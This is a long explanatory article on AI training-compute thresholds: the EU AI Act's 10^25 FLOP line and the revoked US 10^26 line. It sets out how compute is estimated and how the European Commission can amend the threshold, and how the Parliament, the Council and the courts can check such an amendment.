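# How the EU AI Act and US federal rules allow training-compute thresholds to be changed

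## What the EU and US compute thresholds are for

A training-compute threshold is a legal rule that attaches duties to an AI model based on how much computation was used to train it. The European Union and the United States each settled on a threshold in late 2023, within about six weeks of each other. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), while President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set one ten times higher, at 10^26. Drafters treated both numbers as initial values and left the European Commission and the US Secretary of Commerce to revise them.

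### Counting the operations

The models these rules cover are very long lists of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), measures how badly the model predicted the next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes, not the number per second. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs at full speed for a week. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take roughly 53,000 of these chips.

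For most large language models a developer can estimate the total on the back of an envelope. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the usual approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, about two (a multiplication and an addition) as the token passes forward through the model and about four as the correction passes back.

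For a model with 140 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens, C ≈ 6 × (1.4 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.01 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. Training a model of the same size on half as many tokens would take about 5 × 10^24, well below the threshold. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. It overstates the total for sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

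A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Training the 140-billion-parameter model would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 24 days, based on the figures the European Commission uses for that chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, half of it achieved).

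What counts toward the total is partly a matter of choice, and the EU's legislators chose a cumulative count. The relevant passage of the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, includes pre-training (the main run on a mass of data), the generation of synthetic training data, and later fine-tuning. Under the guidelines, a provider, meaning the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, even if it keeps the data private and then discards it. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one. It also gets a 30% margin of error. The developer of the 140-billion-parameter model could therefore estimate its compute in good faith at 8 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold, so classifying a model close to the threshold is something of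 a judgement call.

Heim and Koessler would have counted only pre-training compute. They argue that the evidence linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute, and that re-measuring every tuned version would be inconvenient for everyone. The 1% figure is out of date, since developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training than they did in 2024, but the argument about evidence is harder to dismiss.

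### Why legislators chose compute

Regulators who want to know about a dangerous model before its release can use training compute as a signal, because they cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Large training runs require planning and chips reserved in advance, so providers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold, as *Recital 112* of the Act notes. The recital also points to models that developers intend to release openly, because rules may be much harder to enforce once the files are public.

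Compute is also a practical measure because it is a single number that is easy to calculate. A cloud company can check it from the use of its machines without seeing the customer's data or model design. It rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold exempts small firms and university groups. Heim and Koessler argue that it is also hard to game. Although a developer might tune a model to do badly on a particular test, using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

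The thresholds assume that training compute is related to a model's capability. This assumption rests on "scaling laws", the experimental finding that a model's prediction error falls fairly predictably as training compute increases. Models with lower error tend to be better at useful tasks, and more capable models tend to have greater potential for harm. Each of these relationships is loose. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and the harm a capable model does depends heavily on who is using it and how well the rest of society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

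They would use the threshold only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what those models can do would then determine which safeguards they need. EU law already does something similar for websites, requiring platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks of their services. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, questions whether training compute is a sufficient or even a necessary criterion for estimating a model's risk. A crude filter does little harm if crossing the threshold triggers only a report, but CERRE's objection matters more if it triggers an expensive programme of work. The EU and the US differed a good deal in what they required of models above the threshold.

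### What follows from crossing each line

According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with these capabilities is classified as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models that can do many different tasks.

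The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that the model will meet it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should estimate training compute before the main training run begins, so the notice can be due before training starts. The notice should give the compute figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider estimated it.

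A provider who thinks the presumption is wrong can contest it in the notification, with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties still apply while the Commission decides. The Commission will not exempt a model because its provider has already built safeguards, since in its view the risk remains and the safeguards are part of managing it.

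Four duties follow under *Article 55*, on top of the documentation and copyright rules that apply to general-purpose models more widely:

- The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, wherever they arise in the model's development, release or use.
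- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- It must keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

Providers may follow a code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

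The American order asked for much less. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly trained models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report their training activities and plans, and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they guarded those weights, the results of red-team (adversarial) tests, and the safety measures they had taken.

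The order's reporting clauses required companies above the 10^26 threshold only to disclose what they had done, although Heim and Koessler write at one point that the order required companies to conduct red-teaming and secure their model weights. No clause obliged a company above the threshold to reduce a risk it had found.

The order also set two other thresholds. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. Owners also had to report any computing cluster whose machines were in one data centre, had fast connections and could perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that speed could in theory reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

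### Where the two numbers came from

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its text gives no reason for choosing 10^26, but the threshold was above the training compute of every model then known. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (February 2025) still found no known model over it. Even with no model over it, the threshold had a use, because the reporting duty covered planned training as well as finished models. A threshold just above the compute used for existing models would apply to the next generation while it was being planned.

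The EU threshold came out of political negotiation. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the Commission proposed a law in 2021 that sorted AI systems by risk, and the Parliament and the Council (which represents the member states' governments) later added a chapter on general-purpose models. CERRE attributes the addition to the arrival of models such as ChatGPT during the negotiations. By December 2023 the governments disagreed about how to treat these models. Spain, which held the Council presidency, wanted rules that were stricter for the most powerful ones, while France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead. According to Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, negotiators reached a provisional deal in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December, close to a compromise the Commission had offered. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and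 open source emerges* (2023), relaying a report by the news site Euractiv, gave the figure of 10^25 that same day.

An early complaint was that the threshold was too high. Hacker (2023), a legal scholar, wrote on 9 December that only OpenAI's GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. But the European Commission later explained, in a set of questions and answers, that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were making. It put the cost of training one at tens of millions of euros. Heim and Koessler estimate only $7 million for 10^25, but they count only chip rental for the final run, at a price they themselves call optimistic. On either estimate, few organisations in 2023 were spending that much on a single model.

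So the EU line ran just underneath the leading models of the day, and the American line ran just above them.

### Why a fixed number ages

Neither position could last, because chips give more computation per dollar every year and the largest developers keep spending more. Cheaper computation brings any fixed total within reach of smaller companies. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler reported in 2024, the largest training runs would grow from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about twenty months. If a threshold stays fixed, more and more models will exceed it, including many that are fairly ordinary for their time.

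Better algorithms have the opposite effect. Researchers keep finding methods that get the same performance from less computation, so a later model can match the 2023 version of GPT-4 while staying under the threshold that GPT-4 exceeded. That is a reason to lower the threshold if a regulator is worried about what a model can do in absolute terms, but a regulator who wants to single out the most advanced models would want to raise it. Heim and Koessler concede that the right direction is not obvious.

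The AI Act also defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the standard changes whenever a developer releases a better one, while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until it is amended. In Recital 111, the legislators called the figure an "initial threshold" and wrote that it should change with algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, had described the threshold as a relic of 2023 technology that the Commission had not committed to updating.

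The EU threshold is still in force at 10^25 in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, which includes that year's amendments to the Act. The US threshold is no longer in force because President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalized its own definition. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* entry now lists the order as defunct.

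## What the Commission may change under Article 51(3)

Article 51(3) of the AI Act gives the European Commission the power to change the 10^25 threshold. Under the consolidated text, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2" and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators". It must do so "when necessary", in light of technological developments, so that the thresholds "reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a binding measure by which the Commission changes or adds to the details of a law that the Parliament and the Council have passed. Either of them can block it.

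The Commission can plainly raise the compute threshold under Article 51(3), but it probably cannot replace compute with another measure. Its authority to make many of the changes between these two is uncertain.

### Whether the Commission has to act

"Shall" normally creates a duty, and the legislators could have chosen other wording. The Council of the European Union's (2015) model clauses for delegating power to the Commission offer a choice between "shall adopt" and "is empowered to adopt". The AI Act uses "shall adopt" in Article 51(3) and "is empowered to adopt" in Article 52, for a different power. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* (2025), accordingly calls Article 51(3) a "statutory duty". The European Commission uses looser wording in its 2025 questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, where it writes that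 it "may update the threshold".

The words "when necessary" make both descriptions defensible. The duty arises only once the thresholds have stopped reflecting the state of the art, and Article 51(3) contains no date and no test for deciding when that has happened. By contrast, an earlier EU regulation required the Commission to adopt, by 13 December 2013, delegated acts setting scientific criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the date and Sweden sued. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2015), the EU's General Court found that the Commission had a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation". The duty in Article 51(3) is conditional and much less precise.

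The legislators left Article 51(3) unchanged, without a deadline, when they amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. They did set a deadline for a new power in Article 2(13), which concerns the overlap between the Act's rules for high-risk systems and other product law. The Commission must adopt delegated acts under that power by 2 August 2027, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

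The Commission must act when a condition is met, and it has wide but limited latitude in judging whether it has been. Its own statements could be used against it. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. If both statements are true, it is hard to see how 10^25 still reflects the state of the art. But the first is a reason to raise the threshold and the second is a reason to lower it, so even a judge who found that the Commission had to act would struggle to say which change it should make.

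### The missing threshold in paragraph 1

Article 51(3) refers to thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, but only paragraph 2 contains a number. Under paragraph 1, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable tools such as benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

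The drafting history suggests that the mismatch is an accident. Algolia's *Article 52a* contains an earlier version of the article, in which the Commission was to amend the thresholds "listed in the paragraphs above". The page for a companion annex, *Annex IXc*, links the old numbering to the text that a committee of member states' representatives endorsed on 2 February 2024. The March and April 2024 versions no longer used that numbering. The final article refers more exactly to "paragraphs 1 and 2 of this Article", and whoever changed the wording probably did not check whether paragraph 1 contained a threshold.

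Most of the other changes were similar: "compute" became "computation", "criteria" became "conditions", and the reference to the procedure for delegated acts moved from Article 73(2) to Article 97. In a more substantive change, the final paragraph on Commission decisions requires the Commission to have regard to the criteria in the annex. The draft annex already listed some criteria, but the draft paragraph did not mention any. The wording of the power itself, including "shall adopt" and "when necessary", stayed the same.

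A lawyer could argue that "high impact capabilities" in paragraph 1 is itself a threshold, expressed in words, which the Commission may therefore amend. This goes too far, because the Act defines the term in Article 3, which is not among the provisions that Article 97 lists as giving the Commission power to adopt delegated acts. A more modest reading is that any benchmark used under paragraph 1 will need a pass mark, and that the Commission may set and later amend these pass marks as thresholds. This fits the Commission's questions and answers, which mention "additional thresholds" as one possible update.

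The phrase about benchmarks has a similar flaw. Article 51(3) lets the Commission "supplement benchmarks and indicators", but Article 51 names no benchmarks to supplement. The Act's preamble words this in two other ways. Recital 111, on the European Commission's site, says the compute threshold "should be supplemented with benchmarks and indicators for model capability". Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XI*, a law firm's edition of the Act's rules on delegation, includes recital 173, which refers to a power to amend "the threshold, benchmarks and indicators", including by supplementing the benchmarks and indicators. Recitals help to interpret a law but do not bind anyone. The article makes the most sense if read as recital 111 puts it, with the compute threshold kept and tests of capability added.

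### Up or down

Article 51(3) lets the Commission "amend" the threshold, which can mean raising or lowering it. Its two examples of relevant developments are more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise the threshold, and better algorithms, which can be a reason to lower it. Pinsent Masons treats both moves as open to the Commission. An increase would fit the Commission's promises to cut red tape, and a decrease would reflect what DeepSeek had done.

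The main constraint on the Commission is that the threshold must reflect "the state of the art", which Article 51 doesn't define. In its questions and answers, the Commission equates the term with the most advanced models at a given time, and writes that any update should ensure that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". If this reading is right, the Commission would need to show that models trained with less than 10^25 operations match the most advanced ones before it could lower the threshold. Its belief that a given level of capability is dangerous would not be enough.

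The Commission also writes that the set of models with systemic risk may change with "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". It presumably means that a capability that alarms people one year may be manageable a few years later, once institutions have learned to deal with it. That may well be sensible policy, but Article 51(3) refers only to technological developments, and recital 111 adds only "industrial changes". A delegated act that raised the threshold because of adaptation alone would have little support in the text.

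More broadly, Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it, and makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. Recital 111 narrows the Commission's discretion a little. Thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated risk, and the AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society about them.

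### What only the legislators can decide

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits every delegated act. Legislators may let the Commission supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and they must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power they delegate. Delegated acts must also apply generally, so the Commission could not use one to write a rule for a single named model.

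The distinction between essential and non-essential elements is unclear. The best-known case on it is *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2012), case C-355/10, which concerned the EU's border code. The code allowed additional measures on border surveillance if they affected only non-essential elements. In 2010 the Council used this power to adopt rules that let guards stop, board and seize vessels at sea and take the people on board to another country. The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the rules in full. It held that granting such powers required "political choices", because it involved weighing conflicting interests, and that the powers could interfere with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature had to be involved. The case arose under an older system of delegation, but Article 290 has the same limit.

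The judges also held that the legislators alone do not decide what is essential. The classification must rest on "objective factors amenable to judicial review", and it depends on the field. So although the Parliament and the Council wrote Article 51(3), a particular use of it could still exceed the Commission's powers by changing an essential element.

The figure of 10^25 looks about as non-essential as anything in the Act, since the legislators called it initial and expected it to change. The extra duties look essential, and so does the rule that they apply to models matching the most advanced ones. A change in the number large enough to bring in a different class of company is harder to classify. In the border case, the Parliament argued that definitions fixing the scope of a law are essential elements. The Court decided the case on other grounds, so anyone challenging a drastic change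 could still make that argument.

Article 290 also distinguishes amending a law from supplementing it, and Article 51(3) uses both verbs. The Court explained the difference in 2016, in case C-286/14. Amending means modifying or repealing something the legislators laid down, while supplementing means filling in something they left open, in a separate act that respects everything in the original law. The case concerned a transport funding regulation that allowed the Commission to adopt delegated acts "detailing" the funding priorities. The Commission wrote them into the regulation's annex, and the Parliament successfully argued that a power to add detail was not a power to rewrite the text.

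Advocate General Jääskinen, who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union in that case, thought the distinction purely formal, and little in that dispute depended on it. It matters more here because the Commission has the power to amend the thresholds but to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. It may therefore replace "10^25" in Article 51(2) with a different number, whereas benchmarks and indicators belong in a separate act, which has to leave the rest of Article 51 intact.

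A technical method adopted by the Commission is open to challenge if it doesn't measure what the parent law is about, as a dispute over vacuum cleaners shows. An EU directive on energy labels required the Commission to measure consumption during use, and the Commission adopted a method that tested the machines with an empty dust container. Dyson, which sells bagless models, argued that this ignored an essential element of the directive, according to a press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The General Court dismissed the claim in 2015 but ruled for Dyson in 2018 after a successful appeal. Courthouse News quotes its finding that the Commission had "failed to have regard to an essential element of the enabling act".

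### Six changes the Commission might try

Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations is the easy case, because the Commission would change only one exponent in Article 51(2), for reasons of the type that Article 51(3) names. It would have to explain why it chose 10^26 rather than, for example, 5 × 10^25, but a court would probably defer to that technical judgement. The effect would also be milder than it looks, because a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would lose the presumption but still count as a model with systemic risk if it had high-impact capabilities.

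Lowering the line to 10^24 uses the same verb and has a reason in the text too, algorithmic improvement. The difficulty is whether the lower number would say anything about the state of the art. By the usual formula, a model with 14 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 operations:

6 × (1.4 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.01 × 10^24

That is a tenth of the size of the 140-billion-parameter model that just crosses the current threshold. The Commission would be presuming that every such model matches the best in the world. Article 52(2) lets providers rebut the presumption only "exceptionally". If most of the newly covered providers had good grounds to rebut it, the exception would become the norm, and the threshold would be a poor predictor by the standard of recital 111. A cut of this size would also put heavy duties on many smaller developers, which starts to look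 like a political choice. A smaller cut, backed by evidence that particular models below 10^25 perform as well as the leading models, would be much easier to defend.

Suppose instead that the Commission set the threshold at a tenth of the training compute of the largest known model. If that model took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and it would rise as developers trained larger models. A relative threshold suits the Act well in substance, since the Act's standard for high-impact capabilities is also relative. The Commission's power to "amend" the threshold may well cover this change, because a formula that yields an amount of compute is arguably still a threshold.

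One doubt is that the threshold would change whenever someone trained a larger model, with no new delegated act for the Parliament or the Council to object to. Another is that providers would need to know the threshold while planning a training run, but the figure it depends on may be a competitor's trade secret, which the European Commission must protect under Article 52(6) when it publishes its list of models with systemic risk. The Commission could avoid both problems by calculating the threshold once a year and adopting it in a new delegated act, but it would then be amending the number in the ordinary way.

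The distinction between "amend" and "supplement" in Article 51(3) matters most if the Commission wants to replace compute with a capability benchmark. The argument for allowing this starts from recital 111, which describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force. That wording suggests that the legislators expected better measures. The power to amend also includes a power to repeal, so perhaps the Commission could delete the compute threshold altogether.

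Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend thresholds so that they reflect the state of the art, which deleting a threshold would not do. The Commission can add benchmarks only through its power to supplement, which leaves Article 51(2) in place. It would be safer to adopt a benchmark alongside compute, as a way of evaluating capabilities under Article 51(1)(a). Even then, it is unclear whether a supplementing act could attach a presumption to a test score, as Article 51(2) does to compute, or only give guidance on how to evaluate a model. The Dyson case also suggests choosing the test with care. The Act is concerned with general capabilities, so a benchmark that covered only programming would invite the same objection as testing vacuum cleaners with an empty dust container. A benchmark also has the practical drawback that, unlike compute, it gives no warning before training that a model may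 meet the threshold.

The case for adding the compute used to run a model is weaker. This compute does affect what models can do, since many current ones give better answers when allowed to compute for longer. But Article 51(2) counts computation used for a model's "training", and recital 111 counts only what developers use to improve the model "prior to deployment". That already includes running a model to generate synthetic training data, but not running it to answer customers. A threshold that included compute used to answer customers would measure something other than what the legislators chose.

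The Commission would do better to call the compute used to run a model an "indicator" of capability and add it under the power to supplement. It would need to measure this compute per answer or per task, because the total mostly reflects how many customers the model has. The "additional thresholds" in the Commission's questions and answers might include such a measure, but that document gives no examples and cannot widen a legal power.

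A minimum number of users appears to have some direct support in recital 111, under which thresholds "could take into account" the number of users a model may affect. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has also published an outside study on the subject, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), which carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

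Article 51(2) creates a presumption about capabilities, but a model's popularity is not evidence of what it can do. Under Recital 111, a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact on the market because of its reach. If the Commission required both more than 10^25 operations and, say, a million users, it would turn that "or" into an "and". A very capable model would then escape the presumption until it had enough users, although the provider's duty to notify can arise before training is finished. This comes close to rewriting an essential element. Letting a model qualify on user numbers alone would be consistent with the "or", but the Act already covers user numbers in its criteria for designating individual models.

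### The separate power over Annex XIII

Those criteria are in Annex XIII, and the Commission can change them under Article 52(4). Designation is a decision that a particular model has systemic risk, whatever its training compute. The first criteria, given in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the compute used for training, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Recital 111 also mentions the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. Training compute is thus one of several factors in designation, and the Commission may estimate it from the cost, duration or energy use of the training.

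Article 52(4) empowers the Commission to amend the annex "by specifying and updating the criteria". It doesn't say "shall" or "when necessary", so the Commission may leave the annex unchanged indefinitely. "Specifying" clearly covers making a vague criterion more exact, for instance by stating how to measure autonomy. It is less certain that "updating" covers adding entirely new criteria, though it would be odd if an update could never add anything. Removing most of the criteria would be harder to describe as an update. The compute a model uses when it runs would fit better in the annex than in Article 51(2), since the annex already deals with scalability and tools.

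Any criteria the Commission writes into the annex must still help it decide whether a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, because that is the test in Article 51(1)(b). A new threshold alters the legal presumption for every model on either side of it, whereas a new criterion has no effect until the Commission applies it to a particular model. Article 97 lists the power to change the threshold separately from the power to change the annex, so the Parliament or the Council could revoke one and leave the other in place.

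## How an EU delegated act is adopted, blocked or withdrawn

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without anyone's approval, but the European Parliament and the Council can each block the change. According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, a delegated act enters into force unless one of them objects within three months. An objection needs a large majority, so the easiest time to influence a new threshold is during drafting.

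### Drafting and consultation

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts designated by each member state. The rules for this consultation are in a 2016 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The Commission shares every draft with the experts, and after each meeting it tells them how it intends to take their views into account. If it later changes the substance of the draft, it must let them respond again.

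National experts advise the Commission on a delegated act, but no committee can block it. By contrast, a committee of national experts can block some implementing acts (acts that make sure every member state applies a law in the same way) with a negative opinion, according to the Council of the European Union's *Implementing and delegated acts*. The Commission could adopt a new compute threshold even if all 27 governments' experts disliked it, but this would be unwise because the same governments sit in the Council and could then object.

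The Parliament and the Council receive drafts at the same time as the national experts and may send their own people to the meetings. Members of the Parliament who want a different threshold can therefore tell the Commission, and threaten to object, before it decides.

Article 97 does not mention public consultation, and the 2016 agreement leaves consultation of outside groups optional. But Recital 111 calls for such consultation, and the Commission normally puts draft delegated acts online for comment. The Commission must summarise its consultations in a memorandum attached to the final act.

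### The power to object

After adopting the act, the Commission must notify the Parliament and the Council simultaneously. The three-month objection period starts when both have received the text in all the official languages. Either institution can extend the period by another three months without giving a reason. To protect their time for scrutiny, the Commission has agreed not to send them ordinary delegated acts between 22 December and 6 January or between 15 July and 20 August.

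Article 97 lacks the urgency procedure found in some EU laws, under which a delegated act applies immediately and stays in force unless the Parliament or the Council objects. If a new training method suddenly made the threshold obsolete, the Commission could change it quickly only if the Parliament and the Council both told it in advance that they would not object.

Article 290 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) sets the required majorities. To oppose the Commission, the Parliament needs a majority of its component members, or 361 votes in the present chamber of 720, regardless of attendance. An absence or abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote for the Commission.

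The Council needs a qualified majority to object. Because it is not voting on a Commission proposal, the stricter version applies, which requires at least 72% of member states (20 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Eight governments can therefore prevent the Council from objecting. The Parliament is more likely than the Council to block a new threshold, because the 361 members it needs can come from a few political groups and are easier to assemble than 20 governments.

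The European Parliament has blocked a delegated act on a technical definition before. In April 2024 it voted by 388 to 188, with 47 abstentions, to object to an act on novel foods, according to Parltrack's *Definition of ‘engineered nanomaterials’* (2024), and the act fell. In 2022 it let through a much more controversial act, which classed some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments. Two of its committees had backed an objection, but the full Parliament did not reach the 353 votes then needed to block the act, EU Law Live reported.

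Neither the Parliament nor the Council can amend a delegated act. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and most members of the Parliament preferred 3 × 10^25, they would have to choose between accepting 10^26 and keeping the current 10^25. An institution that objects must give its reasons, according to EUmonitor's *Procedure for delegated acts*, so the Parliament could explain what it would accept. The Commission could then adopt a revised act, which would start a new three-month period, or leave the threshold at 10^25.

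### A calendar for an act adopted on 1 February 2027

If the Commission adopted a new threshold on Monday 1 February 2027 and delivered all the language versions that day, the three months would end on 1 May, or on 1 August with an extension. Both dates fall on a weekend, so EU rules on time limits would move the deadline to the next working day.

The act would still have to be published in the EU's Official Journal, which normally happens after the objection period ends. A recent example is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out how very large online platforms must share data with researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Council received it on 2 July 2025, so the three-month objection period ended on 2 October. It was published on 9 October and took effect on 29 October, according to era.gv.at's *Delegated act on data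 access enters into force* (2025). That was 27 days after the objection period ended, and the table adds the same delay to the two later dates.

| What the Parliament and the Council do | End of the objection period | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Both tell the Commission early that they will not object | The day the second one does so | February 2027 at the earliest |
| Neither objects nor asks for more time | 3 May 2027 | About 30 May 2027 |
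| One extends the period, but neither objects | 2 August 2027 | About 29 August 2027 |
| Either objects | The day of the objection | Never; the threshold stays at 10^25 |

Article 97 sets no minimum period, so an act could legally enter into force within days if Parliament and the Council both tell the Commission early that they will not object. March is more realistic, because each must take a formal decision. The Commission can also shorten the final step by having the act enter into force the day after publication, or lengthen it by choosing a later date to give providers time to prepare.

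Drafting is likely to take longer than all of this. The European Commission opened a call for evidence on the data-access act on 25 April 2023 and received 133 contributions. It published a draft on 29 October 2024, received another 109 contributions, and adopted the act on 1 July 2025, 26 months after the call for evidence. The act entered into force 30 months after the call. At the same pace, adoption on 1 February 2027 would have required a call for evidence in November 2024 and a published draft by about the end of May 2026.

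A new compute threshold should take less time than the data-access act. That act created an online portal and procedures for requests and mediation, and the Commission had to consult a board of national regulators and the EU's data protection supervisor. An act on the threshold could consist of one operative sentence and a few pages of reasons. A fair guess is that drafting would take six months to a year if the Commission already knows which number it wants, and two years if it wants to add capability benchmarks and has to settle how to run them.

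The Commission's efforts to cut regulation could further slow the adoption of a delegated act. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) reports that the Commission reviewed the delegated and implementing acts due in 2026 and deprioritised 30% of them. The Commission also promised to scrutinise such acts more closely and to assess their effects where it expects them to be significant. An act that changes the compute threshold may well need such an assessment, because the threshold decides which companies have to run an expensive safety programme.

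### How long the power lasts

The legislators gave the Commission the power in Article 51(3) for five years from 1 August 2024. The power renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the term ends. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before the term ends. For the first term, the report is due by about the end of October 2028, and the deadline for opposing renewal is about the end of April 2029.

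The Parliament holds its next elections in June 2029, so the outgoing members will have to decide on renewal in their last weeks of business. If they do nothing, the power will continue until 2034. Article 97 doesn't specify what the Commission's report must contain. The Commission could use it to explain why it has or hasn't changed the threshold, but a short factual report would probably meet the requirement.

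Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, even if the Commission has never presented an act. Revocation requires the same majority as an objection. Under the 2016 agreement, an institution considering revocation must tell the other two at least a month before it decides. The revocation takes effect the day after it is published in the Official Journal, or on a later date named in the decision.

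Revocation stops the Commission from adopting further delegated acts, but it does not undo those already in force. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and the Parliament then revoked the power, the threshold would stay at 10^26. The Commission could no longer lower it by delegated act, so the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the AI Act through the ordinary legislative procedure, and only the Commission can propose such an amendment.

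Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment, changed Article 97 but not the rules for the compute threshold. Point 37 of the regulation (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) replaced paragraphs 2, 3 and 6 of the article. The new paragraphs add two delegated powers. One covers overlapping product rules in Article 2(13), and the other lets the Commission update a list of AI system types used when authorising the bodies that inspect high-risk systems. Both run for five years from 27 July 2026.

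The term of the delegated power under Article 51(3) still starts on 1 August 2024, as in the older wording reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 97*. The objection period and its extension, the renewal rules and the right to revoke are also unchanged. The amending regulation does not amend Articles 51 to 55.

### Asking a court to annul a new threshold

After an act enters into force, opponents can ask the EU courts to annul it under Article 263 of the Treaty. They have about two months from publication to do so. Cases are slow, and the act normally continues to apply until they are decided.

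Member states, the Parliament and the Council can sue without showing that the act affects them. The Parliament can sue even if it lacks the votes to block an act, because a decision to sue needs only a majority of the votes cast. For example, a vote of 300 to 250 against a new threshold would not block it, but the same majority would be enough to take the Commission to court. The Parliament would need a legal argument to sue, whereas it can object on purely political grounds. In the transport-funding case of 2016, it won against an act that had already entered into force.

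To challenge the act in court, a company has to show that the act concerns it directly and needs no further implementing measures, or that the act singles it out individually. If the Commission lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^24 operations, a provider with a model trained on 7 × 10^24 would have a reasonable claim because it would have to notify the Commission and take on the extra duties. The Commission might reply that the company should first contest the presumption and then challenge the decision it receives. If the court agreed with the Commission, the company could still argue in that later case that the threshold was unlawful.

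If the Commission raised the threshold, probably no private party could sue. Providers would have fewer duties, and a campaign group or a worried scientist would not be directly concerned in the legal sense. Realistically, only a government, the Parliament or the Council could bring the case.

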